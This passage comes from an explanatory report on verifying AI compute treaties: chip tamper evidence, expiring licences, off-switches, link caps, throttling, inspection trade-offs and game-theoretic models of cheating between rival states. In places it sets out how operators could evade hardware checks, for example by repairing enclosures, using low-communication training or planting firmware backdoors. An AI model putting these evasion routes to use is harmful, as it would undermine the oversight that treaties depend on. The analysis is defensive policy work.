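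The argument depends on how often inspectors visit. The 100,000-chip run in the earlier example takes 145 days. If inspectors came once a year on a known date, an operator could start the run the day after a visit and finish about seven months before the next. The inspectors might then find the damaged enclosures, but the model would already exist. If they came every 90 days, they would arrive at least 55 days before the run ended.

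It also depends on whether the operator can repair the evidence. Suppose the operator has tampered with a share *s* of its chips, and an inspector who examines a tampered chip has a chance *p* of noticing. If the inspector examines *n* randomly chosen chips from a large data centre, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *sp*)ⁿ

If the operator has altered 20,000 of 100,000 chips and can't hide the damage, an inspector who examines 20 chips has a 99% chance of finding an altered one. If repairs fool the inspector nine times out of ten, that chance falls to 33%, and the inspector would need to examine about 150 chips to raise it to 95%. If the repairs are perfect, examining more chips won't help. Hidden tampering is a realistic concern, since Petrie and Aarne cite research suggesting that people can defeat some Cold War-era seals.

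The best way to stop an attacker from hiding tampering by repairing the enclosure may be to derive the device's private key from the enclosure itself. The enclosure's walls contain a conductive mesh, and the key depends on the mesh's electrical properties, which vary slightly from one enclosure to another. Cutting the mesh changes these properties and destroys the key. To hide the damage, an attacker would have to recreate the mesh almost exactly or copy the key before breaking in. A verifier could also check the enclosure remotely by asking the device for a signature, which would make frequent checks much cheaper. Deriving the key may take seconds, however, so Petrie and Aarne suggest adding sensors that react within milliseconds.

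Chips also stop signing when they fail for innocent reasons, so the operator would have to hand over every dead device, as with location checks.

Ansari's claim that physical attacks do not scale is less convincing when a violation needs only a few altered devices. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a few compromised devices could secretly pass training results between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Each cluster's log would include only its own share of the FLOP, so every cluster could stay below the cap. If ten devices out of 100,000 were altered, examining 1,000 at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding one. Inspectors would therefore need to concentrate on devices that connect clusters.

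Some attacks don't break the seals that inspectors check. An operator can exploit a mistake in the firmware without opening the enclosure. Ansari considers a back door added during design or manufacture the more serious threat from a state, because it could affect an entire production run. Open designs and random scans offer some protection, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden changes become harder to find as chips become more complex.

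Tamper evidence is therefore a sensible standard when a violation requires physical changes to many chips and inspectors can visit several times a year. It is not enough on its own against a state that helped design or build the hardware.

### Questions from the hardware-security workshop

In their report on the August 2024 workshop, O'Gara and colleagues asked which quantities best measure AI work without slowing the chip, and whether those measurements would remain reliable if developers deliberately changed how they trained. They also asked how to check training data when only some of the chips in a cluster handle it.

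O'Gara and colleagues also want researchers to retest existing security parts, such as protected memory and trusted execution environments, for use in enforcing a treaty, which would make them much more valuable targets. Much of the past work on tampering involved smart cards and other low-power devices, so its results may not apply to chips that use hundreds of watts. Without help from AI chip makers, researchers may have to start with programmable chips instead of AI chips.

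The report also warns about false alarms. If each chip's enclosure wipes its keys when it detects an intrusion, and does so by mistake once in a thousand years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about two chips a week. Each loss could interrupt training and require an investigation.

Privacy concerns are another obstacle. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which gave government agencies a way to listen to encrypted calls. Public opposition and weaknesses in the technology prevented its wide adoption. O'Gara and colleagues expect similar suspicion of monitored AI chips, so they recommend limiting the monitoring mechanisms to the most powerful hardware and strictly controlling what data leaves the chip.

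They also point out that manufacturers are selling more and more chips without these mechanisms. CNAS estimated that secure chips would take up to four years to develop and another four to become sufficiently widespread. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider methods that work on existing chips especially valuable, even though built-in hardware would be harder to tamper with.

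## Limiting or switching off chips

A chip that can count its own operations could also stop when the count reaches a limit. Meters and inspections only reveal a breach, and someone must then persuade or force the operator to end it. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare preventing breaches to payroll tax, which employers withhold from wages so that the government does not have to recover it later.

The designs differ mainly in how much lawful work they stop along with the forbidden work. Expiring licences, off-switches and supervised power cuts stop a chip completely. A cap on data links blocks large training runs but leaves most inference unaffected, and throttling only slows the chip.

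### Expiring licences

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. The chip does not need an internet connection, because its owner can request the licence by email and load it by hand. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a simple version that manufacturers could send to existing chips as a firmware update.

Each licence is a small file that names one chip, allows a certain number of clock cycles and carries the regulator's signature. The firmware checks the signature and the chip's identity, then records the licence number so that the owner cannot reuse the licence. The chip counts down the cycles and halts at zero until it gets another licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an A100 about eight days.

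The licence covers everything the chip does, so a regulator could not use it to stop training while leaving inference running. It would be most useful against theft and smuggling, because whoever held the chips would have to deceive the regulator to keep them working. In an emergency, the regulator could also shut down all licensed chips by refusing to issue any more licences.

How quickly regulators can stop a chip depends on the length of its licence. If they stopped issuing eight-day licences, a violator could complete at most about 6% of the 145-day example run before its chips halted. Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, suggests six-month licences, which would be long enough for the whole run. In his version, the chip checks the licence against a trusted internal timer when it starts up, so a chip that isn't restarted might keep running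 after its licence expires. Owners could also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones.

Short licences could fill a chip's secure memory, which may have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licences. At one licence every eight days, 100 entries would last just over two years. A chip without enough secure memory could instead send the regulator a new random number with each request and accept only a licence made for that number.

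Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, and that chips could have the update within a year. He thought the work would probably be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish between kinds of workload. His estimates were rough because he did not have the chips' internal designs. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has the main security features required, but it doesn't show how much secure memory is free.

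The firmware version is also fairly easy to attack. If the manufacturer signs one flawed release, anyone who has not updated their chip to a later version can exploit the flaw indefinitely. The design does not protect against physical attacks, and owners of existing chips would need a reason to install the update. Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future purchases.

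### Off-switches built into the chip

A regulator could not reliably switch off a smuggled chip by sending it a signal, because the chip may be in an unknown building with no internet connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

He would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each one controls a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data:

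1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero, so the chip cannot work.
2. The block generates a random number, and the owner passes it to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks in the main design contain no secret key to steal, and the parts of a modern AI chip are smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve. Petrie also proposes mixing several block designs, some without any cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock the whole chip.

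Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. But if each of a million chips had 1,000 blocks and every block needed two licences a day, the authority would have to issue two billion a day. Software could automate this, though the authority would need very reliable computers.

Nobody has built a prototype, and the design could protect only new chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms, although it is among those a treaty would need most. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion. He treats defending against a state as a more ambitious goal, since a state might help design or manufacture the chips.

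### Switching off under supervision

Governments could switch chips off now without new hardware. Operators would shut down the chips and disconnect the power, and the inspectors and cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose for counting chips could confirm that the chips stayed off. Power readings would also be much easier to interpret than at a working data centre, because a building that draws almost no power cannot be training a large model.

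Petrie calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward method of governance, but notes that, for commercial and strategic reasons, chips are often located where there is little oversight. Cutting the power is also the most disruptive method, because it stops all lawful work on those chips too. A government that left the agreement could expel the inspectors and restore the power, whereas chips with expiring licences would still stop once their allowance ran out.

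### Capping the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart propose limiting data links to stop large training runs while allowing inference to continue. They would divide a data centre into "pods" of about 128 chips. The chips within a pod could exchange data at full speed, but each pod would have only a very slow connection to the outside. This should impede training across pods, which requires exchanging gradients for every parameter, but not inference, which only requires a pod to receive and send text.

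They work through an example with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Suppose each pod trains its own copy of the model on different data. After every step, it has to send out its gradients and receive the average from all the pods. At two bytes per parameter, that is

405 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 810 GB

in each direction. A step took 6.2 seconds in Meta's training run, so each pod would need a connection of about 131 GB per second.

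For inference, the same model can read about 5,000 tokens a second on 16 chips, which would be 40,000 a second on 128. Each token takes up 17 bits, so the pod needs

40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second

or 85 KB per second. Generating text is slower than reading it and needs less. Ordinary training therefore requires about 1.5 million times as much data as inference.

A violator would probably use a training method designed for slow connections. In one such method, DiLoCo, each pod trains alone for many steps before exchanging results. Other methods compress the gradients. Scher and Thiergart assume that each approach reduces traffic 100-fold and that a violator could combine them. A pod would then exchange 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB per second, and the gap between training and inference would shrink from a factor of 1.5 million to about 150.

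They suggest a cap of one megabit (125 KB) per second, just above what inference needs:

| Activity | Data per pod, each second | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with text | 85 KB | 0.7 |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 MB | 105 |
| Ordinary training | 131 GB | 1 million |

Under this cap, even a compressed exchange would take 18 hours instead of about ten minutes, so training would be roughly 100 times slower.

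This holds only if the pods have to exchange results every 100 steps. In 18 hours, a pod could complete about 10,500 steps. If it could train alone for that long without harming the model, the cap would hardly slow the run. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite tested up to 500 steps between exchanges. A model with 1.1 billion parameters performed slightly worse than normal at 125 steps and worse still at 500. That leaves a reasonable margin, but the experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used small models. Rahman reports that developers have since used this family of methods in a run of about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so someone should repeat the calculation with current methods before a treaty relies on it.

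The violator could also split the layers of one large model among the pods. The pods would then pass along intermediate results for each token instead of gradients. If the results for each token consist of 5,000 16-bit numbers, the cap allows 12.5 tokens a second. Compressing them 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens a second, far below the 2.6 million or so that Meta's run processed.

The equipment would be fairly simple. A physical switch would set each pod's connection to either the capped speed or full speed, and cameras and inspectors would check its position. At the capped speed, loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so the operator would need full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The operator could also use these full-speed periods to exchange gradients, though separate limits on incoming and outgoing data might prevent this.

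Inspectors would also have to look for hidden connections. Researchers have trained a small model over links of 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone connection. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

They rate the method's feasibility as high and expect it could be ready in less than two years, which makes it one of the most practical near-term checks in their report. It requires only minor changes to existing network equipment, and inspectors never need to see the operator's code. Their optimism seems justified for the equipment but less so for the cap, which they describe as an illustration.

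Text services would lose little speed under a well-chosen cap, but services that produce images, audio or video might exceed it. The cap would also miss some training. At the speed assumed earlier, one pod of 128 H100s would need about 310 years for the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP example run, but about 226 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that MIRI proposes. Nor would the cap do much to slow a developer that spent most of its computing power generating training data through inference.

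O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions that would work inside the hardware. In the first, the manufacturer assembles a fixed group of chips that can connect at high speed only to one another. Repairs are awkward because the group must accept replacements for broken chips but reject additional ones. In the second, each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and limits their number, and a regulator can raise or lower the limit. This version would probably need encrypted links, which Nvidia's Blackwell systems now have. In both versions, the operator might get around the limit by sending data through the server's main processor, although this would slow training.

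If separate network equipment enforces the cap, a government can lift it as soon as training becomes safe or the government decides to break the agreement. The Berkeley-led study proposes a more permanent approach, which is to build chips that are practical only for inference.

### Slowing a chip down

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits that slow a chip by a chosen amount while it is working. They are meant to restrain a model that may be acting dangerously, without shutting down everything else on the chip. This aim differs from a treaty verifier's, but the design is still useful evidence about what a hardware limit would cost to build.

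The circuits restrict the chip's access to memory, since restricting its arithmetic would take a more invasive redesign. Ma and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, tested them on a simulated A100 in both stages of inference, reading the prompt and generating the answer. The table shows how much speed the chip lost at the strongest setting:

| Restriction | Reading the prompt | Generating the answer |
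|---|---|---|
| Main cache cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Main cache takes eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% |
| Main cache sends data at one-eighth of the rate | 66% | 19% |
| Each core can use one-eighth of its local memory ports | 63% | 17% |

The four restrictions need very little extra hardware. Three need roughly 5,000 to 11,000 extra one-bit storage circuits each, and the fourth needs none. During prompt reading, the chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. On an A100, 80,000 cycles is less than a tenth of a millisecond (the paper's figure of 50 milliseconds appears to be a mistake). Six programs that did not involve language models generally lost much less speed, except for one that relied on local memory. By contrast, turning off some of the chip's cores slowed almost everything.

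These results suggest that manufacturers could build such a limit cheaply, but nobody has made a chip with it. The experiments did not include training, but training uses large matrix multiplications like those involved in reading a prompt, so the same restrictions would probably slow it too. Even an 80% loss of speed would only extend the example run from 145 days to about two years. Ma and colleagues also assume that nobody can alter the chip itself, which is too optimistic when a state owns it.

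### Foster's planned licensing bill

Foster has wanted compulsory licences since at least May 2025. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), he was then planning a bill to track exported chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, which would be technically harder than tracking. The Chip Security Act, which he went on to co-sponsor, requires only location checks. Foster explained later that month that the act calls for a study of licensing but does not make licences compulsory.

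He now plans to introduce a separate licensing bill in 2027. It would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before operating, Infobae reports. How long licences last and who issues them will matter more than the general requirement, and both remain open until he publishes the bill's text. Nvidia has not volunteered anything similar. The safeguards it announced in November 2026 involve location tracking and site visits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

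Foster also has a broader aim than stopping smugglers. He expects that large chip owners will have to report what they are doing, and a licence that needs renewing would give regulators a way to enforce that requirement. He hopes that international meetings on AI safety would then have to settle concrete conditions for getting a licence.

### Who would hold the keys

A licensing system creates a new point of failure. An attacker who destroyed the authority's signing keys would eventually stop every licensed chip for good, and one who stole them could issue unlimited licences, making the off-switch useless. A long network failure could also shut down chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

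Petrie would keep encrypted backups of the keys in several widely separated places and use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all. Licences would last for days, giving owners time to restore communications or carry new licences to the data centre on a storage device. These precautions are sensible, but longer licences give violators more time as well as protecting honest owners better against failures.

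The more serious objection is political. Whoever issues the licences could withhold them in a trade dispute or a war, and a country that depended on licensed chips could lose much of its computing power within days. China already claims that Nvidia's chips can be shut down remotely, which Nvidia denies, and a compulsory licence would make that fear realistic. Foster accepts the objection and says that other democracies would not tolerate a US president deciding alone who may run AI chips.

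Foster proposes splitting the signing key among several countries. If six countries each held a part and any four could issue a licence, no single government could cut off an owner, and the system would still work if two of the six refused to cooperate or lost their parts. But any three could together block licences. Foster has in mind the democracies that control the chip supply chain, and one of his goals is to keep advanced chips away from China. This might reassure the Netherlands or Japan, but it would give China no reason to trust the system unless China also held a part of the key.

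Offline licences partly address fears of surveillance, because the regulator needs to know only which chip a licence is for and gets no remote access to the chip or its data. The owner also gets some warning, since a chip keeps working until its current licence runs out, but the regulator can still refuse to renew the licence.

### The effect on exports

A chip that another government can disable gives foreign customers much more reason to worry than one that only reports its location. Chip companies therefore have good reason to fear losing sales to suppliers such as Huawei.

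Supporters reply that licences could open markets that are now closed. Petrie suggests that governments might allow sales to otherwise prohibited customers if they could later stop the chips from working. O'Gara and colleagues agree this is possible, but caution that governments might need extremely high confidence in the technology before relaxing existing controls. They think reliable checks are more likely to help avoid new restrictions on countries that are neither adversaries nor close allies.

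Recent events strengthen that argument. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced plans to limit exports of advanced chips to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia had warned in July that this could have "a material impact on our business". It has little left to lose in China, where its sales to data centres were already close to zero. But licences could help it keep customers in Southeast Asia if the Commerce Department accepted them as an alternative to export limits. In 2023 the department suggested that it might exempt chips with built-in limits from its controls. Without a firm offer of such an exemption, a manufacturer that added licences on its own would risk losing customers and might gain no new markets.

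## What rival states would have to reveal and accept

A government that signed a treaty on AI training would have to let a rival's instruments or inspectors near some of its most valuable computers. Even a highly accurate check would be useless if that government refused to install it or the rival refused to believe the result. Laboratory tests don't raise these problems, because one team owns the chip, chooses the jobs and knows the right answers. When Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around an H200's power cables, nobody worried about what else the coil might pick up. Under a treaty, the chip's owner would worry about that, and the other side would wonder whether the cable really feeds the chip.

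Mistakes also have more serious consequences under a treaty. A false alarm in an experiment lowers a score, but one under a treaty could lead to a demand to enter a building that contains military secrets.

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and foreign policy, draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. The access a state needs to judge a rival's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. This problem is worst when forbidden and permitted work take place in the same building. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise from outside, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An AI training cluster falls between the two because it is conspicuous, but its chips may also run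 commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

### What a check could expose

To find out whether a run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the job. From these, according to the War on the Rocks article, they could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work. The methods described in earlier sections could hide much of this, but each leaves some doubt:

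| Secret | How it could leak | Way to limit the leak | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design | Inspectors read code and training records | Repeat the work in a trusted cluster, or have a guarantee processor sign a short statement about the run | Both sides must trust the cluster, and the full processor does not exist yet |
| Model parameters | Inspectors copy checkpoints | The operator keeps the files and hands over only hashes | The verifier must still test some of the files inside a sealed facility |
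| User data | Verifiers repeat prompts and answers | Zero-knowledge proofs, or a random sample replayed in a sealed facility | Proofs cost too much to cover everything, and a sample can miss rare violations |
| Military work | Probes or inspectors reach chips that run classified jobs | Put those chips in small pods and check only the data links | A pod of 128 H100s could still complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 226 days |
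| Site locations | A registry or timed signals show where chips are | The chip reports only that it is in a permitted area | The verifier must trust the chip's key and software, and a hidden site never reports |

Military work is probably the hardest of these to handle, because a government may refuse to let anyone monitor it. If a treaty let each side exempt 100,000 H100s for defence, those chips alone would be enough for the 145-day example run.

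Satellites can already find the biggest data centres, so their locations are less sensitive. Declaring small or military sites would reveal more, and in a war the rival could use the declared locations to choose targets.

Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty would involve some exposure. They would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, because they think robust checks on chip use probably require it. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later reduce the number of inspections. This order makes technical sense, but it puts the most intrusive checks at the start, when the two governments trust each other least.

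### Three inspections or seven

Since some doubt always remains, governments have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert. The inspections would reassure Washington but also give it opportunities to spy.

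Better measurements would not settle the equivalent question for AI. Suppose a verifier checks 300 data centres in a country every day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, roughly what Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in their simulation. It will get about 110 false alarms a year. With seven inspections a year, it can follow up 6% of them, and with three, less than 3%. It would choose the most suspicious cases, and engineers might reduce the number of alarms, but somebody still has to decide whether a treaty is worth signing when most alarms will go unexplained. Domestic opponents could cite every unexplained alarm as a reason to demand more access.

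The negotiators never agreed on the number of inspections. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise of five inspections might not have been enough. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection. Rivals could make a similar bargain on AI by limiting only the data centres that each can see from outside. That would be a reasonable start, but violators would need fewer chips each year, and the most important violations could move to sites that the treaty didn't cover.

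The article acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable. A state that expects its lead in AI to become a permanent monopoly has much less reason to accept equality.

### Does better detection expose more?

The article tests its argument on an imagined treaty under which the United States and China must declare in advance every training run above a threshold and allow it to be monitored. The treaty would give each side warning of the other's large training runs but would set no caps. A jointly run technical body would compare reports from the chips with inventories, and would ask for limited access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation.

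According to War on the Rocks, the AI tools that make such a treaty easier to police also make it harder to accept. Even a series of brief reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in the reports could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these clues with satellite images, power use and hiring, or store them until better tools can extract more. The article therefore proposes "filterability", meaning that monitoring must separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side must be able to check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed.

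How much a rival learns depends heavily on what data leaves the site. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry records nine readings a second from each chip, or 777,600 a day. A guarantee processor could replace these with a signed yes-or-no answer. If each of 300 sites answered once every three months, the rival would receive 1,200 answers a year. The answers would arrive on a fixed schedule, so their timing would not show when a laboratory finished a run. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway gives the operator its own copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can check what has been disclosed.

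In theory, these designs address much of the objection. But neither device has been fully built yet, and according to the article, filterability against a hostile state is a conjecture.

A short answer may also not be enough when something looks wrong. If a site fails to report, the verifier will want to see records or send an inspector, and the operator will have to reveal more. Better detection reduces how much the operator reveals in these cases, since a check that cut the 110 false alarms to 11 would spare the operator 99 such requests. The article's warning is therefore stronger when better monitoring means collecting more data than when it means drawing more accurate conclusions from the same data.

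### RAND's model of restraint

Even a perfectly private check works only if the states want to keep the agreement. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, uses game theory to examine when they would. It models two rival states racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. Neither state can directly observe whether the other is complying.

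The model has two stages. In the first, each state decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what it wants for domestic reasons. In the second, the states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each period, a state can comply with the agreement, race openly or cheat in secret.

Restraint is possible only if both states can see what their own companies are doing, because a government that can't see this can't prove compliance to anyone else. If one state doubts that the other will make its industry visible, restraint can fail even though both would prefer it. Sytsma and Moon conclude that the outcome depends on whichever state finds transparency more burdensome. They therefore recommend that states consider helping a rival build its oversight, for example through shared monitoring platforms.

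In the second stage, fear of catastrophe may deter a state from cheating, since a dangerous AGI could harm its creator too. This fear does little to deter a state that mainly wants to build AGI first. To be deterred, such a state has to expect its rival to catch it and respond.

The threat of a response weakens as AGI gets closer. A simple calculation, separate from RAND's own model, shows why. Suppose AGI has a chance *h* of arriving in any month, and a cheat has a chance *d* of being caught immediately. If it is caught, cooperation ends and it loses a value *P* in every later month before AGI arrives. Cheating does not pay as long as

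gain from cheating < *d* × *P* × (1 − *h*) ÷ *h*

where (1 − *h*) ÷ *h* is the expected number of months left. At *h* = 2% this is 49 months, so a detection rate of just over 20% is enough to deter a cheat that stands to gain the value of ten months' cooperation. At *h* = 20%, only four months are left, and even certain detection would not deter it.

RAND concludes that, shortly before AGI arrives, only measures that affect what happens afterward may still deter cheating, and that states should prepare these measures early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes one such measure, an arrangement for sharing the prize. It also suggests, based on its model, that good information could make this last stage more dangerous, because a state that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own to avoid losing everything.

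These results depend on several assumptions:

- **AGI gives a decisive advantage.** If a small lead soon disappears, cheating gains less and the losing side can still respond later.
- **AGI arrives at a recognisable moment.** If capabilities grow gradually, there may be no clear final period in which punishment stops working.
- **Two states decide everything.** A real agreement would need help from other countries that have chips, and one of those countries might break it.
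- **States believe in a shared danger.** Fear of catastrophe will not restrain a government that thinks its own AGI will be safe.

How much verification has to do also depends on what states are assumed to prefer. In Gan's model, both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does. Even a country that knew its rival had paused would want to break the agreement, so reassurance alone would not be enough. Some analysts believe that states would rather keep an agreement if others keep it. In that case, verification only has to show them that their rival is complying. Nobody knows which description fits the United States and China better, and the answer may change as AI improves.

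The finding about domestic oversight depends least on these details, because even a willing government can't prove facts about its AI industry that it doesn't know.

### Trusting the other side's equipment

Each side may distrust a monitoring device built by the other. The operator may suspect that the device contains a hidden transmitter for spying, as China's complaint about location tracking of Nvidia chips suggests, while the verifier may suspect that it hides violations. Three precautions could help, and they work best together.

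The two sides could start by designing the device jointly and publishing every detail, so that engineers from both countries could attack the design before either government relied on it. Joint design and full publication are much more realistic for a current probe or a guarantee processor than for a whole AI chip.

A factory might not follow a safe design, so the next precaution is to inspect devices at random. One side could deliver 1,000 finished devices, and the other could randomly choose 100 to take apart and compare with the design. The rest would go into data centres. If 30 of the 1,000 had been altered and the inspectors could recognise them, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only three had been altered, the chance would be 27%, which is too low for the devices that connect clusters.

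Neither side should be able to predict or influence which devices are chosen. Each could pick a secret number and send the other side a hash of it, which would prevent the sender from changing the number later. Once both hashes had arrived, the two sides would reveal their numbers and combine them to select the devices.

Finally, both sides could inspect the devices before and after installation. They should dismantle only unused ones, because a device that had been used in a data centre might contain secrets. Tamper-evident seals would protect the others, and the operator could destroy them at the end of their life while the verifier watched. The two sides could also install one processor each, give both the same data, and release a report only if the two results matched exactly. A false result or hidden message from one processor would then block the report. But a processor could also block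 an accurate report by giving a different result, so the two sides would need a way to settle disagreements.

None of this would reveal a flaw that both design teams had missed, because every device would contain it. Governments should therefore consider what would happen if the equipment failed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much cheating first would improve a state's chance of winning the race. If an agreement relies only on verification, either side can suddenly leave, but once one side is caught cheating, the other can immediately resume training too. If chips instead enforced the limit, a state that had secretly unlocked its own could race ahead while its rival's were still locked. Verification alone may therefore be the more stable choice between rivals, as long as the checks remain reliable.

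Some Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026) describes three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, as well as discussions with governments and industry.

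### The US-China AI dialogue

Official talks are much less ambitious. On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. They did not discuss export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, and their governments agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

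These arrangements include no verification or enforcement mechanisms, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. The article compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals less secretive and reduce the risk of accidental conflict.

Even an incident channel requires information that governments may not have. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He added that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires such reports. The main US agency for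 testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. These weaknesses support RAND's point that verification begins within each country.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways to test advanced models before release and to keep people in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he afterwards announced an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No measurement of a chip could confirm that a person had made the decision, so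 the methods described above would do little to check this promise.

Trump also said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention no discussion of how either country would verify the other's compliance. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

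## Testing the whole system

A treaty would rely on several methods at once, including a chip registry, power readings, declarations and inspections. Researchers have tested how well some of these work separately, but nobody has published a test of the complete system against a team trying to cheat it. For now, a feasibility study has to combine results from separate experiments, and its conclusion depends on how compatible those results are.

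### What a study has to establish

A violator will look for the least protected route, so a study has to cover every route. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four colleagues, divides verification into four tasks. The verifier must confirm that declared work took place, that it followed the rule, that the declared chips did no other work, and that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. Suppose a system would catch 99% of false declarations, forbidden jobs and extra work on declared chips, but only 40% of hidden clusters. A sensible violator would hide a cluster, so the system's detection rate would be about 40% in practice. The most convincing evidence on hidden clusters would come from a blind search, in which one team sets up a cluster and another tries to find it without knowing where it is or whether it exists.

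Detection and false-alarm rates should come from tests by people who know how the detector works, gain something by beating it and did not build it. These testers should report the result for the best disguise as well as the average. The tests also need to be large. If a detector catches all of *n* independent attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses less than 1% therefore takes about 300 attempts without a miss. Showing that 100,000 chips would produce no more than one false alarm a day takes about 300,000 chip-days of permitted work without a false alarm, such as 1,000 chips running for 300 days.

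The time to detection should run until the verifier is confident enough to act. Baker and colleagues list steps that could follow an ambiguous alarm, such as asking for clarification, investigating, and demanding more intrusive checks or a pause in the cluster's work. If an alarm came on day 30 of the 145-day example run and these steps took 90 days, governments would have 25 days left to stop the run. A study could measure the time to detection by starting mock violations on dates the verifier does not know.

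To test secrecy, outside experts could try to work out the operator's secrets from everything the verifier collects. Power probes are a real concern here. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical side channels to recover the design and parameters of neural networks, and even to reconstruct users' text. Human auditors can follow up on surprising results, but they may also leak secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much auditors see. In an extreme version, which they cite from a 2025 report by Harack and others, auditors volunteer to be physically isolated.

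Monitoring equipment can also give hackers new ways into a data centre. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, therefore recommends in a 2026 report on automated AI research that the government build its model verifiable data centre separately from its most secure one.

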